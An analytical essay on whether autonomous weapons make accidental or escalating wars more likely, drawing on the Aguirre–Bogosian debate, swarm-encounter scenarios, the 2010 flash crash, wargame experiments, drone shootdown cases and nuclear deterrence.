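The break-even figures above concern wars of ordinary size. A war between nuclear powers would kill so many people that even a tiny rise in its likelihood could outweigh the lives that autonomous weapons save. In the comments on Aguirre's essay, Bogosian supposed that automation might prevent a quarter of the roughly 87,000 deaths a year in conflicts involving states, or about 650,000 deaths over three decades. He also assumed a 10% chance of nuclear war over the next few decades and 4 billion deaths if it happened, which gives an expected toll of 400 million. The 650,000 lives are about 0.16% of that toll, so a rise in the chance of nuclear war from 10% to 10.016% would cancel the saving.

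Aguirre's own example was an increase from 10% to 11%. Bogosian agreed that this would outweigh the lives saved, but thought it too pessimistic. Nobody can measure a change as small as 0.016 percentage points, and the same calculation would favour autonomous weapons just as strongly if they made nuclear war slightly less likely. The dispute therefore depends on whether machines fighting machines could plausibly turn a crisis into a war that neither government wanted.

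### An encounter between two rival forces

Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, describe the danger of two swarms meeting during a severe political crisis. Jürgen Altmann is a physicist and Frank Sauer a political scientist, and both belong to a committee that campaigns for arms control of robots. Suppose, for example, that the two navies in the disputed strait each keep 500 armed drones in the air. Both have authorised their drones to return fire without a person's approval, because a coordinated attack could destroy the whole swarm in seconds.

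1. *Sensing.* A drone's camera records a bright flash beside a rival drone. The flash is sunlight on metal.
2. *Classification.* The software compares the flash with what it has learned about missile launches and concludes that the rival has fired.
3. *Response.* The drone can dodge, wait or shoot. If the attack is real, waiting could cost its side the swarm, so it shoots.
4. *Counter-response.* The rival's software detects a missile, correctly concludes that it is under attack, and fires back.
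5. *Widening.* More drones join in, and some of their fire reaches a crewed ship or a radar station on the coast.

Only the second step contains an error. From the fourth step onwards, both sides' software correctly reports an attack, so better target recognition could make the original mistake rarer but would not end the exchange once it had started.

The more drones are flying, and the longer they fly, the rarer the mistake would have to be. If the software wrongly reports an attack once in every 100,000 hours of flight, 1,000 drones in a 30-day standoff would fly 720,000 hours and produce about seven false alarms. The navies could require several drones to detect an attack before any of them fires. That would help if one drone had a faulty camera, but drones running the same software in the same sunlight may all make the same mistake.

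People have the most influence before the encounter, when officers decide where the drones fly, how close they may go to the rival's drones, and what they may do if attacked. Once the flash appears, the first four steps could be over in less than a minute. Altmann and Sauer put the delay on a communication link at up to a few seconds and the time a person needs to think at a few minutes. A supervisor who happened to be watching might cancel the first shot if the radio link worked. Later, officers can still hold back ships and aircraft that have not yet joined the fight, and governments can decide whether to treat the clash as an accident.

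Whether an exchange of fire grows or fades depends on both sides' rules for responding. If one navy's software answers each attack with *a* times as much fire as it received, and the other's with *b* times as much, each full round multiplies the amount of fire by *ab*. If both answer with 20% more, *ab* is 1.44, and after ten rounds the fire is 38 times its initial level. If one answers with 20% more and the other with 20% less, *ab* is 0.96 and the fighting fades. One cautious navy can therefore stop the escalation, but it has to shoot less than its opponent. The drones will also run out of ammunition, which ends the fighting unless it has already spread to other forces.

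Neither navy can calculate *ab* in advance, because each knows only its own rule. Altmann and Sauer argue that no army could test or train for such an encounter, because rivals do not share their software. They give a harmless example from April 2011, when the pricing programs of two booksellers on Amazon reacted to each other and raised the price of an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million before one of the sellers stepped in.

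### What stopped the flash crash

The usual analogy for a war that escalates at machine speed is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. Markets were already falling that afternoon when a fund manager set a program to sell a large number of E-mini contracts, futures that track the S&P 500 share index. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the program sold at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

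High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought the contracts for about nine minutes and then sold heavily for three minutes. Their selling raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster. For the next minute and a half, the traders' computers passed contracts back and forth with one another because too few other investors wanted to buy.

At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange completed none of them, according to IFM (2011), a study from the Institute for Financial Markets. Selling pressure then eased, buyers returned and prices began to recover. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the fund's program kept selling into the rising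 market until 2:51. Interrupting the loop for a few seconds was enough, so nobody had to find the program that had started the trouble and switch it off.

The pause worked because every order for the contract passed through one exchange, which could halt trading for everyone at once. Altmann and Sauer's main point about the analogy is that states have no comparable authority above them to enforce common rules. If only one navy's drones paused for five seconds, the other side could use that time to destroy them.

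Markets also have a remedy for what happened before the pause. After the crash, exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices, but no one can reverse a missile strike that has sunk a ship. The pause also worked on a day when no major news had caused the final plunge. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee to the American regulators thought five seconds might be too short if a big news event set off the next crash. In the strait, the first shot would be that kind of event, and any officer who used a pause to check the facts would learn that the other side really had opened fire.

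Such a spiral may be less common than the analogy implies. Trading programs interact constantly, and Altmann and Sauer note that small crashes and interventions happen every day. Rival swarms would meet far less often. But exchanges learned where to put their safeguards from frequent failures, while armed forces would have to learn from a handful of encounters, any of which might kill people.

### Predictable to its owner, exploitable by its enemy

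An armed force wants to know which targets its weapon will attack and under what conditions. Aguirre argues that this predictability becomes a weakness when the opponent is another machine. If a drone always breaks left when a missile approaches, the enemy will learn to aim left. The drone's owner then has a reason to make its maneuvers less predictable, even though this also makes the drone harder for the owner to understand. Both sides would also compete to react faster, so Aguirre expects encounters that nobody can foresee and that move too quickly for anyone to stop. He adds that an ability to hold back would look like a military disadvantage.

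Aguirre later asked, as an open research question, whether designers can make a system both predictable and hard to exploit. A reader replied that computer security had already answered this. Security engineers treat any behaviour they don't understand as a bug, and probably as a way in for an attacker. The developers of the operating system OpenBSD regard every crash as a security problem, because it shows that they were wrong about how the system works. Engineers do use randomness, but only in narrow places that they understand well, such as choosing a secret key. By this reasoning, a weapon is harder to exploit if its owner fully understands it.

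The reply is convincing about manoeuvre. A designer can let a drone choose at random between turning left and right while fixing the conditions in which it may shoot. The owner then knows everything the drone might do, but the enemy still cannot guess its next turn, so the conflict Aguirre describes is not inevitable here.

A drone that shoots only after being hit follows a simple rule that its owner fully understands, but an enemy who learns the rule can safely surround the drone before attacking. Commanders may therefore conceal what will make their drones shoot, which makes a rival more likely to provoke fire by mistake.

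The comparison with computer security also concerns one system at a time. Two programs that their owners understand perfectly can still interact in ways neither owner expected, as the booksellers discovered. So the reply answers Aguirre's claim that armies must choose unpredictable weapons, but predictable ones could still interact badly.

### Speed as an advantage and a danger

Armies might accept this risk because speed wins battles. Altmann and Sauer expect that a side that waits for a human decision will lose to one that doesn't, so both sides will remove the human check that has stopped past errors, including false warnings of nuclear attack. They also think swarms would tempt governments to attack deliberately. Swarms are cheap, put no soldiers at risk, and can overwhelm a defence from many directions at once, so the side that attacks first gains a great deal. Both effects require two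 sides with similar weapons. Altmann and Sauer say the escalation they describe would not occur against an enemy without autonomous weapons, which excludes most of the one-sided interventions of recent decades.

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, agrees with much of this diagnosis. His dissertation, which Aguirre quotes, concludes that widespread deployment is "likely to undermine stability because of the risk of unintended lethal engagements". However, he recommends regulation to reduce the danger. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), Scharre, Michael Horowitz and Alexander Velez-Green trace the risk of unintended escalation to the need to fight at machine speed and to automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for errors. They also expect some automation to make accidents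 rarer and to give leaders more time in a crisis.

Horowitz, a political scientist, developed the argument about speed in a 2019 article and a talk of the same name. According to GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, he focuses on the potential of autonomous weapons to act faster and to reduce human control over choices on the battlefield. NTI's *Risky Business* reports his warning that an army fighting at machine speed can win sooner but also lose sooner. A government that fears losing a war quickly has a reason to strike early or to hand more decisions to its machines, even if it would prefer to do neither.

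Fear of losing control is also a reason for restraint. Horowitz argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), an article mainly about nuclear forces, that leaders do not like to limit their own options on escalation and that armed forces want full control of their most destructive weapons. "Militaries want their systems to work", he writes, and a system with serious safety flaws does not work. Strict testing also slows adoption, and the difficulty of validating AI for critical systems has been a key obstacle in the American armed forces.

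These restraints should be weaker for drones than for nuclear weapons, because an army can tolerate losing a drone. Horowitz also expects them to vary over time. People tend to overestimate a new technology at first and later trust it too little. Automation bias does the most damage in the early period, when commanders know least about how the weapons fail.

### RAND's wargame and later experiments

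RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and eight colleagues, describes the best-known wargame of such a crisis. RAND is an American research institute that does much of its work for the armed forces. The game simulated a conventional conflict in a world where AI and autonomous systems are widespread. Players commanded crewed and uncrewed forces and could choose how much autonomy to give their machines.

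The speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players also changed their machines' autonomy settings during the conflict to show resolve, much as a government might put its troops on alert. This suggests that in a crisis like the encounter in the strait, commanders may deliberately loosen human control as a threat, when a false alarm would do most harm. Wong and colleagues also concluded that machines will probably understand human signals worse than people do, especially signals that an opponent wants to calm things down. Crewed forces seemed to deter better than uncrewed ones, though replacing crewed forces with uncrewed ones did not necessarily look like a weaker commitment to an ally.

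RAND describes the report as exploratory, and one game cannot show how likely escalation is. The designers of any such game must decide how quickly the machines react and what they react to, so the result partly reflects those decisions. The game does show that experienced researchers could construct a believable path to accidental escalation. To learn whether autonomy caused the escalation, they would need to run the same crisis many times with and without autonomous weapons. RAND recommended more games with other scenarios.

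Researchers have since used stronger designs on related questions. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes crisis games run as a randomised trial in early 2023. The players had at least ten years' experience in national security, and the organisers varied what players knew about a rival power's use of AI. The games can show how people respond to an opponent's AI, but they do not test how two sides' weapons would interact.

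League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, replaced the human players with AI players, which controlled two nuclear-armed states in a militarised border dispute. They conclude that nobody yet knows where AI escalation comes from and that researchers should find out. Their experiment tests automated command, in which AI makes a government's decisions, a much broader role than that of a drone that returns fire in a strait.

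*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) lists unanticipated escalation and poor reliability in unfamiliar surroundings among the dangers of weapons that use AI to choose targets. By contrast, a RAND study of July 2025 judged that AI's net effect may be to strengthen international stability, according to *Militaries are going autonomous but will AI lead to new wars*. These assessments are compatible because the RAND study considered AI as a whole. Better intelligence could make deliberate war less likely while autonomous weapons make accidental clashes more likely.

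### Whether armies would field weapons they cannot trust

Bogosian's second premise was that armies will hand decisions to machines only when the machines are competent. Horowitz's points about testing and control support this premise. So does the risk of machines attacking their own side, since even an army indifferent to enemy losses wants to avoid its own. Altmann and Sauer accept that this risk is a strong incentive to keep people involved.

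That incentive works best against faults that show up in an army's own tests. The Patriot shootdowns showed that some faults appear only in war, and an encounter with an unfamiliar rival's swarm is especially hard to rehearse. A weapon could perform perfectly in every trial and still escalate a conflict because of how its rules interact with those of a rival's weapon.

Competition can also lead an army to accept weapons it trusts less. In 2016 Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defence, said the United States would not let machines decide to kill, except when events move faster than people can react. But he acknowledged that the country might face a rival "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are" and would then have to decide how to compete. An army facing possible defeat by such a rival may reasonably choose to use a weapon it does not trust.

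The sceptics are probably right that armies will reject obviously unreliable weapons. But that gives much less assurance about weapons that work reliably on their own and become dangerous when they interact, because no single army can discover that problem by testing.

### Whether a clash of machines is a war

A second reply is that autonomous weapons can cause an incident but not a war, because only tactics are automated and people remain in command. On this view, the drones in the strait may shoot at each other for a minute, but people will have hours or days to decide whether to mobilise an army or bomb a capital.

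This is a strong reply when the fighting stays among drones. The Patriot shootdowns ended after the first shot partly because the victims were allies, whose forces had no orders to fire back. Rival governments could also stop after the first exchange. Whether losing only machines would make that easier is a separate question.

The reply is weaker if the exchange destroys something commanders think they need. Suppose the swarm was protecting an aircraft carrier. Once the drones are gone, the carrier's captain must decide within minutes whether to attack the enemy's missile launchers or wait and risk being hit. A person makes that decision, but the machines have created the pressure to attack first. Decision-support systems could add to that pressure if officers under stress accept recommendations without checking them.

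Governments can also delegate decisions beyond tactics. Horowitz notes that fear of losing a conventional war very quickly could push nuclear states to authorise local commanders to launch nuclear weapons. That would remove the separation between tactics and command that the sceptics rely on. But people would make that choice before the crisis, and a ban on autonomous weapons would not forbid it.

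### How far distance slows a war

Weapons also take time to reach their targets, however quickly software decides to fire them. A discussion of this point followed Christian Ruhl's *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report*, written for the charity adviser Founders Pledge. The report lists faster decisions, automation bias and greater complexity among the strategic risks of military AI.

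One reader argued that Ruhl should ask what forces a quick decision. If a missile needs half an hour to arrive, a government gains little by responding in half a second and has good reason to wait for its other sensors to confirm the warning. The reader concluded that sudden machine-speed wars are likely only where deciding takes longer than the weapon takes to have an effect, as in short-range fighting, cyberattacks, propaganda, and attacks with lasers and similar weapons. The reader added that more sensors and better software for combining their data could expose false alarms sooner, so some automation would make accidents less likely.

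The time available to react depends on distance as well as speed. A drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour crosses one kilometre in 20 seconds but takes 20 minutes to cross 60 kilometres. A missile travelling at one kilometre a second covers that distance in a minute. Officers would have time to telephone each other if two swarms of slow drones were based on opposite coasts, but not if the swarms were circling a few hundred metres apart.

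Ruhl agreed that physical limits are real, but argued that a fast clash can make a slow war more likely. His example was an exchange of automated cyberattacks that accidentally reaches part of a rival's nuclear command network. The rival might think the intrusion was preparation for a first strike, and then make a terrible decision at human speed. He also agreed that automation could give people more time to decide, but only if states choose to use it that way.

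Machine speed alone is unlikely to take two countries from peace to general war in minutes, but it could cause a lethal clash where forces are already close together. What happened next would depend on human judgement under pressure. Forces are this close in places such as contested straits, disputed borders and the air around rival fleets, where most of the world's dangerous military encounters already happen.

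### Which bans would remove the risk

The exchange in the strait can happen only if two forces are within range of each other and both have weapons that are allowed to return fire without a person's approval. The main proposals affect these conditions very differently.

| Version of a ban | Effect on an exchange between rival swarms |
|---|---|
| Total ban without exceptions | Removes automatic fire on both sides, including ship defences |
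| Altmann and Sauer's comprehensive ban | Removes it for mobile autonomous weapons; fixed automatic defences are a grey area |
| Two-tier approach, legal test only | Mostly leaves it, because drones that attack drones at sea can obey the laws of war |
| ICRC | Limits where, when and how long such weapons operate; removes those it counts as unpredictable |
| Aguirre's ban on slaughterbots | Leaves it, unless separate rules on human control cover these weapons |

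An exception for defensive weapons may matter less than it first appears, depending on what the weapons shoot at. A Phalanx gun destroys an incoming missile but does not attack the ship that launched it, so it cannot continue an exchange of fire, although it could start one by hitting an aircraft in error. A weapon that automatically attacks the source of incoming fire does continue the exchange. Altmann and Sauer observe that some existing systems can do this, and that they blur the line between defence and offence. A treaty meant to prevent accidental war could allow the first kind of weapon and require a person's approval before the second kind fires.

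Human approval would help only if the person had more time to think than the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. A rule on human control would therefore need to keep rival forces far enough apart that an officer has time to check a warning, and it would also need to cover remotely operated weapons.

Altmann and Sauer consider a narrower agreement of this sort, in which the leading military powers would limit or rule out encounters between swarms and would exclude nuclear weapons as targets. They reject it partly because the powers would lose too much military capability to accept it. But the comprehensive ban that Altmann and Sauer prefer would take the same capability, and more, from those powers, so the objection applies even more strongly to that ban.

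Ruhl favours confidence-building measures over a legally binding ban. These are practical steps that rivals take to avoid misunderstanding each other. Horowitz proposes one such measure, an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the 1972 agreement in which the American and Soviet navies agreed to keep clear of each other's formations and not to simulate attacks. It would give rivals a forum for sharing information about the AI-enabled systems they deploy. Officers who knew more about a rival's drones could keep their own at a safer distance, and could explain an accident afterwards. They could not use the forum to stop an exchange of fire already under way, because the software would fire back before they could contact each other.

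## Whether the loss of machines rather than people calms a crisis

A clash between drones becomes a war only if a government decides to fight over it, and that decision may depend on what the government has lost. Bogosian argued in 2017 that violence between machines has less "political sting" than violence between soldiers. One government can compensate another for a destroyed drone but not for a dead crew. He thought fights between machines should be easier to settle, even if machines start shooting sooner than people would. He later compared such fights to flash crashes, which often pass without causing a recession.

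He also argued that fast automatic defences discourage deliberate attack. Surprise works partly because people are slow to react, so a government will hesitate to launch a surprise attack if it expects return fire within a second. This is persuasive for a defence that can survive the first blow, such as a gun that shoots down incoming missiles, but less so for swarms of drones, which Altmann and Sauer expect to favour whoever attacks first. The speed that deters a planned attack also leaves no time to recognise a false alarm. Whether fast defences make war less likely depends on whether planned attacks or false alarms are the greater danger in a given crisis, and nobody has measured that.

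### More incidents, each less dangerous

Critics reply that governments will be readier to risk a clash that is easy to settle. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's institute for disarmament research, warns that armed drones may lower the political threshold for using force by making it look less risky. In a debate with Bogosian, Aguirre similarly expected autonomous weapons to widen conflict because their users would lose few lives and spend little money, and because victims would find it harder to tell who had sent the weapons.

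Bogosian replied that doubt about the attacker might also prevent immediate retaliation. An attack in September 2019 gives his argument some support. Drones and cruise missiles hit two Saudi oil plants, and the Houthi movement in Yemen claimed responsibility. The American and Saudi governments blamed Iran, but neither bombed it.

Bogosian also said it was a mistake to equate a lower threshold for conflict with more expected harm. Let *a* now be the factor by which automation multiplies the number of incidents, and *b* the factor by which it multiplies the chance that an incident becomes a war. The expected number of wars is then multiplied by *ab*, so wars become more frequent only if *ab* is greater than 1.

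Suppose two rivals with crewed forces have 20 armed incidents a decade, each with a 1% chance of becoming a war, for 0.2 expected wars. If automation triples the number of incidents but cuts the chance of each becoming a war to a quarter, there will be 60 incidents at 0.25% each, or 0.15 expected wars (*ab* = 0.75). If it instead quintuples the number of incidents and cuts the chance only to 0.4%, there will be 100 incidents and 0.4 expected wars (*ab* = 2).

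Some clashes that begin between machines will still kill people, which limits how far *b* can fall. If 40% of clashes between machines kill people, and those are as likely to lead to war as incidents between crewed forces, *b* is at least 0.4 even if governments never go to war over the loss of machines alone. The number of wars would then rise if incidents became more than 2.5 times as common.

### Wargames with and without a crew

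The best evidence on *b* comes from a wargame experiment in Lin-Greenberg (2022), *Wargame of Drones*. Lin-Greenberg randomly assigned 28 participants with military experience to seven teams. They played American military planners responding after Katunia, a fictional state in a territorial dispute with an American ally, shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft in the ally's airspace. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three learned that it was a crewed plane and that all four people aboard had died. The scenario was otherwise the same, and each team had 30 minutes to write a plan.

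None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended military strikes, and one agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator". They preferred measures such as condemning Katunia at the UN, escorting later flights with fighters, or a show of force near the border. All three teams that lost a crew recommended strikes, and two of them also sent troops into Katunia to recover the bodies.

Seven teams is a small sample, but the result is unlikely to be chance. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, there would be a 1 in 35 chance that the three teams that chose strikes were exactly the three that had lost a crew. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American officers. On average, they chose milder responses to losing a drone than to losing a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived.

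The public reacts in much the same way. In his doctoral dissertation, *Remote Controlled Restraint*, Lin-Greenberg (2019) asked 1,609 American adults how their country should respond to a shootdown. When the pilot had died, between 24% and 30% chose an airstrike on the missile site, depending on the adversary's strength, compared with only 6% to 10% when the aircraft was a drone.

Nobody played Katunia in the wargames, so they show how Americans first respond to a loss, but not whether the crisis would have become a war. They also support only part of Bogosian's argument. The teams showed restraint because they did not much mind losing a Predator, and compensation had little to do with it. But Lin-Greenberg expects stronger retaliation if repeated losses make it hard for a state to continue its operations, which he thinks would happen sooner to states with few drones.

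### Drones that states have lost

In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace. Russia denied losing any aircraft and took no visible action. In November, Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and a pilot died. Russia responded by bombing Turkish-backed rebels and a Turkish supply convoy in Syria, and by imposing sanctions. The pilot's death was probably the main reason Russia reacted more strongly the second time, though the jet was also the second aircraft it had lost to Turkey in about a month.

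On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down a Global Hawk, a US Navy surveillance drone worth about $130 million. President Trump prepared to strike three Iranian sites but called off the attack. He wrote on Twitter the next day that he had stopped it ten minutes beforehand, after a general told him 150 people would die, which he thought disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned drone. The United States responded with a cyberattack instead. According to Lin-Greenberg, Trump said a person aboard would have made "a big, big difference". The World (2022) concludes that the shootdown did not lead to a wider war because the aircraft was a drone.

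The same case gives critics some support. An Iranian commander said that a crewed American patrol aircraft with 35 people aboard had been flying near the drone, and that Iran had chosen not to shoot it down. If so, the absence of a crew made Iran more willing to fire and the United States more willing to stop. By Trump's account, the United States also came within minutes of killing many people over the loss of a drone.

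The drone exchanges between India and Pakistan in May 2025 are harder to interpret. India bombed sites in Pakistan on 7 May, after gunmen had killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. Over the next few days each country accused the other of sending drones across the border, and India said Pakistan had sent 300 to 400 in a single night. By 10 May they were attacking each other's air bases with missiles, and they agreed to a ceasefire that day. Drones may have given both governments a way to retaliate without risking pilots, or they may have been a step towards the missile strikes. People had already died on both sides, so the episode is not evidence of how either government would have responded to losing only machines.

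An older survey suggests that the calming effect may be weaker in India than in the United States. CNAS's *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force*, a study by a Washington think tank whose researchers included Horowitz and Scharre, surveyed 263 Indians in 2016. The respondents were somewhat more willing to escalate over the loss of a crewed aircraft than over the loss of a drone, but the difference was not statistically significant. They were also substantially more willing than Americans to escalate over a drone. The researchers suggested that Indians might be more used to cross-border clashes.

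### Whether incidents become more common

The evidence on *a* mostly supports the critics. In Lin-Greenberg's dissertation, 78 military officers considered an attack on a chemical weapons facility, with a 50% chance that the enemy would attack the American force. Of those told that drones would carry out the mission, 63% said they would launch it, compared with 31% for a crewed bomber and 8% for ground troops. Members of the public showed no significant difference.

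Officers were also much more willing to shoot at drones. When an enemy attack aircraft approached a friendly base and did not answer the radio, 51% would shoot it down if it was a drone and 10% if it had a pilot. In a wargame based on a similar scenario, teams facing a piloted jet wondered whether the pilot was lost or defecting. Teams facing a drone more often assumed hostile intent, and several skipped warning shots. A fighter pilot on one team pointed out that nobody would be aboard to see them.

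NATO countries have behaved similarly. MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* reports that they typically try to shoot down Russian drones that enter their territory. But when three Russian fighter jets entered Estonian airspace in September 2025, NATO aircraft intercepted them and did not fire. Lin-Greenberg concludes that drones have made confrontations more common, but that those confrontations have not necessarily escalated.

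The surveys allow a rough comparison of *a* and *b*. An incident requires one side to send an aircraft and the other to shoot it down, so *a* is roughly the increase in willingness to send multiplied by the increase in willingness to shoot. The willingness to retaliate for a drone, divided by the willingness to retaliate for a crewed aircraft, is a stand-in for *b*.

| Drone compared with crewed aircraft | CNAS, American public | Lin-Greenberg, American public | Lin-Greenberg, officers |
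|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to send it | 1.2 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| Willingness to shoot it down | 1.6 | 3.9 | 5.0 |
| *a* | 2.0 | 4.3 | 10 |
| *b* | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.30 (public figure) |
| *ab* | 0.7 | 1.3 | 3 |

In all three columns, *b* is well below 1, as Bogosian would expect. But the product *ab* falls on both sides of 1, mainly because the surveys differ on how readily people would shoot down a drone, so the evidence settles little. The products are also not forecasts, because approving of an action in a survey is different from ordering it, retaliation is not the same as war, and the questions described different situations.

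### When nobody gives the order

Almost all this evidence concerns remotely operated drones, with people deciding whether to send them, whether to shoot them down and how to respond. Lin-Greenberg, quoted in MIT News, treats what will happen "when more drones are more autonomous" as an open question.

Automatic return fire could leave people no time to choose restraint. In one of the dissertation's wargames, a team that lost a drone first agreed to destroy the missile site, then settled for a show of force because it feared escalation. Trump also approved strikes on Iran after it shot down an American drone in 2019, then called them off. If the drones in either case had been authorized in advance to attack whatever fired on them, they could have hit the missile site before anyone reconsidered.

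The size of the loss may matter too. A single Predator is nearly disposable, but losing a swarm that protects an aircraft carrier could push the captain to attack even if nobody had died. In the wargames, players talked more about preventing future attacks and protecting their country's reputation than about revenge. Those concerns would remain after a battle between machines, and would be stronger if the battle left people exposed to attack.

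Autonomy could also make it harder to judge what a rival intended. After an accidental clash, a government could truthfully say that nobody had ordered its weapons to fire. If the rival believed this, it would have good reason to accept compensation, as Bogosian hopes. But a government that had ordered an attack could say the same. The wargames did not test this uncertainty, because the players knew that Katunian forces had fired the missile.

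### Safe to use, yet prone to escalation

Bogosian asked Aguirre how autonomous weapons could make dangerous escalation more likely and yet seem safe to the people who use them. If the weapons were dangerous, Bogosian reasoned, governments should notice and hold back.

Each use can become safer while the total risk grows. If incidents between two rivals rise from 20 to 100 a decade while the chance of war from each falls from 1% to 0.4%, the expected number of wars doubles, even though an officer would be right to think that any one incident is now less likely to cause a war. Much of the harm from a war would also fall on the rival and other countries rather than on the officer's government.

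Armies that use these weapons may also misjudge the risk. They can test their own weapons thoroughly without learning how those weapons will behave when they meet a rival's. A long run of harmless incidents could give them false confidence. If 100 incidents each have a 0.4% chance of becoming a war, there is about a 67% chance that none will.

This answer shows that Bogosian's question does not expose a contradiction, but it does not show that governments will take too many risks. A government that notices that incidents are becoming more common can send fewer drones or keep them further from a rival's forces.

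### What a ban would change

Bogosian points out that remote control protects soldiers as well as autonomy does. Remote control would also produce most of the effects described here. If a ban left remotely operated drones lawful, rivals would still be readier to shoot them down than crewed aircraft, and the side that lost a drone would still be less inclined to retaliate.

This point also weakens Bogosian's case for autonomous weapons. If remote control can provide the calming effect of bloodless losses, that effect is no reason to give up human approval of each attack. Replacing a remotely operated drone with an autonomous one protects no additional crew, so it gives no new reason for *b* to fall, and automatic return fire could make it rise. *a* could also rise, because an army would no longer need an operator for each drone and because software could start a clash that nobody had ordered.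 A ban that covered weapons built to fight other machines would therefore probably make war less likely where the alternative to autonomy is remote control.

Bogosian's argument is stronger where remote control does not work. If an enemy can jam radio links, an army without autonomous weapons may have to send crewed aircraft and vehicles. It would probably send them less often, but each loss could kill people and make the crisis harder to settle. Rival navies would have good reason to jam each other's drones in a crisis, so a ban could have this effect where accidental clashes are most likely.

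## Nuclear deterrence and the military uses of AI that a ban would leave alone

Deterrence between nuclear powers could fail without drones firing at each other, if a government doubted that its nuclear forces would survive a first strike, believed a false warning of one, or feared losing a conventional war before it had time to think. Sceptics of a ban say that autonomous weapons do not determine strategic stability. Three other military uses of AI are relevant to that claim: uncrewed systems that find or destroy second-strike forces, software in nuclear warning and command, and decision-support systems that speed up conventional war.

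### Hunting submarines and mobile missiles

Second-strike forces survive mainly by hiding. Submarines stay submerged, and lorries move missiles around the countryside. To disarm a rival, an attacker has to find every launcher, track it, and get a weapon to it before it moves or fires. AI could help find the launchers. Horowitz's examples are drones that watch mobile missiles continuously, software that combines data from many sensors almost in real time, and underwater sensors placed in advance between Greenland, Iceland and Britain.

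He doubts that this would be enough to disarm a nuclear power. *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, the 2019 paper he wrote with Scharre and Velez-Green, explains why, using the hunt for a missile submarine as an example. The searchers must detect an object, recognise it as a missile submarine, fix its position, and track it until a weapon is within range. This can take hours or days. Cheap underwater drones are small, so their sensors have a short range and their batteries soon run down. Gliders that draw energy from differences in water temperature last much longer but are too slow to follow a submarine. Signals carry little data under water and do not travel far, so the drones depend on surface relays, which an enemy can jam. Narrow straits are easier to watch, but only Chinese and British submarines have to pass through them to reach their main targets, and China also has land-based missiles that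 can reach the whole United States.

The attacker would also have to succeed against every launcher at about the same time. If it had a 95% chance of sinking each of ten submarines, and the attempts were independent, it would sink all ten only 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). If it had a 99% chance of destroying each of 100 mobile missiles, it would destroy them all 37% of the time. One surviving missile could destroy a city, so few governments would accept such odds. But the attempts may not be independent. A new sensor that exposed one submarine would probably expose others of the same design, and if success against one guaranteed success against all, the chance of sinking all ten would be 95%.

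Horowitz accepts that the threat would grow if AI and related technologies advanced faster than most experts assume. Rapid progress in software would weaken his argument about the difficulty of processing data, but not his arguments about batteries or the physics of seawater. Even if its forces were safe, a government that believed they were exposed might put its missiles on higher alert or let local commanders launch them, and either step would make an accidental launch more likely.

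Most of this activity lies outside any proposed ban, including the use of unarmed drones to follow submarines and report their positions, and of torpedoes that an officer aims and fires. The main exception is an armed underwater drone that attacks submarines on its own. Autonomy adds a real capability here, because an officer can often approve an attack from the air by radio but may be unable to contact a drone deep under water. Arming the drone also removes the wait for a ship or aircraft to arrive. A total ban would prohibit such a drone, and the ICRC's proposal would restrict it. A treaty based only on the legal test would probably allow it, because a missile submarine is a lawful target with few civilians nearby. None of these treaties would stop drones from tracking submarines, which is the hardest part of hunting them.

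Missile defences can also weaken a country's ability to retaliate, by shooting down missiles that survive a first strike. Vladimir Putin presented Poseidon, a nuclear-armed torpedo, as Russia's answer to American missile defences. Few campaigners want to prohibit automatic missile defences, so the ban most of them want would still allow some of the autonomous weapons that matter most to nuclear deterrence.

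### Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked several Russian air bases with small drones that it had smuggled into Russia on lorries. The drones took off from wooden cabins near the bases and struck aircraft parked in the open, including bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. American officials estimated that about 20 were hit and roughly half of those destroyed.

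President Volodymyr Zelensky said that 117 drones took part, each with its own pilot. The pilots flew them by video over Russian mobile-phone networks. According to the SBU, when some drones lost their signal, software flew them along a planned route to a designated target and set off the warhead. The attack was therefore mainly remotely operated, and people had chosen which bombers to attack. Whether the drones that lost their signal counted as autonomous weapons depends on how much of the choice was left to the software in the last few seconds, which is unclear from the SBU's account.

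The case supports the sceptics. Cheap drones damaged part of Russia's nuclear force, and Ukraine could have carried out nearly the same attack under a ban that allowed remotely operated weapons. Russia's published doctrine allows it to use nuclear weapons after an attack on military sites that would disrupt its nuclear retaliation, but it did not use them. Its missile submarines and land-based missiles were unharmed, so the episode provides little evidence of how a government would react to a threat to its whole second-strike force.

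Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, cites a second case in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026). He warns that autonomous weapons could attack nuclear sites and provoke nuclear retaliation, and writes that India launched such an attack during its 2025 war with Pakistan. The strike that caused the most alarm was a missile attack on an air base near the headquarters that oversees Pakistan's nuclear arsenal, and Kimball offers no evidence that software chose the target. Like the Ukrainian attack, the strike shows that conventional weapons can endanger nuclear forces whether or not they are autonomous.

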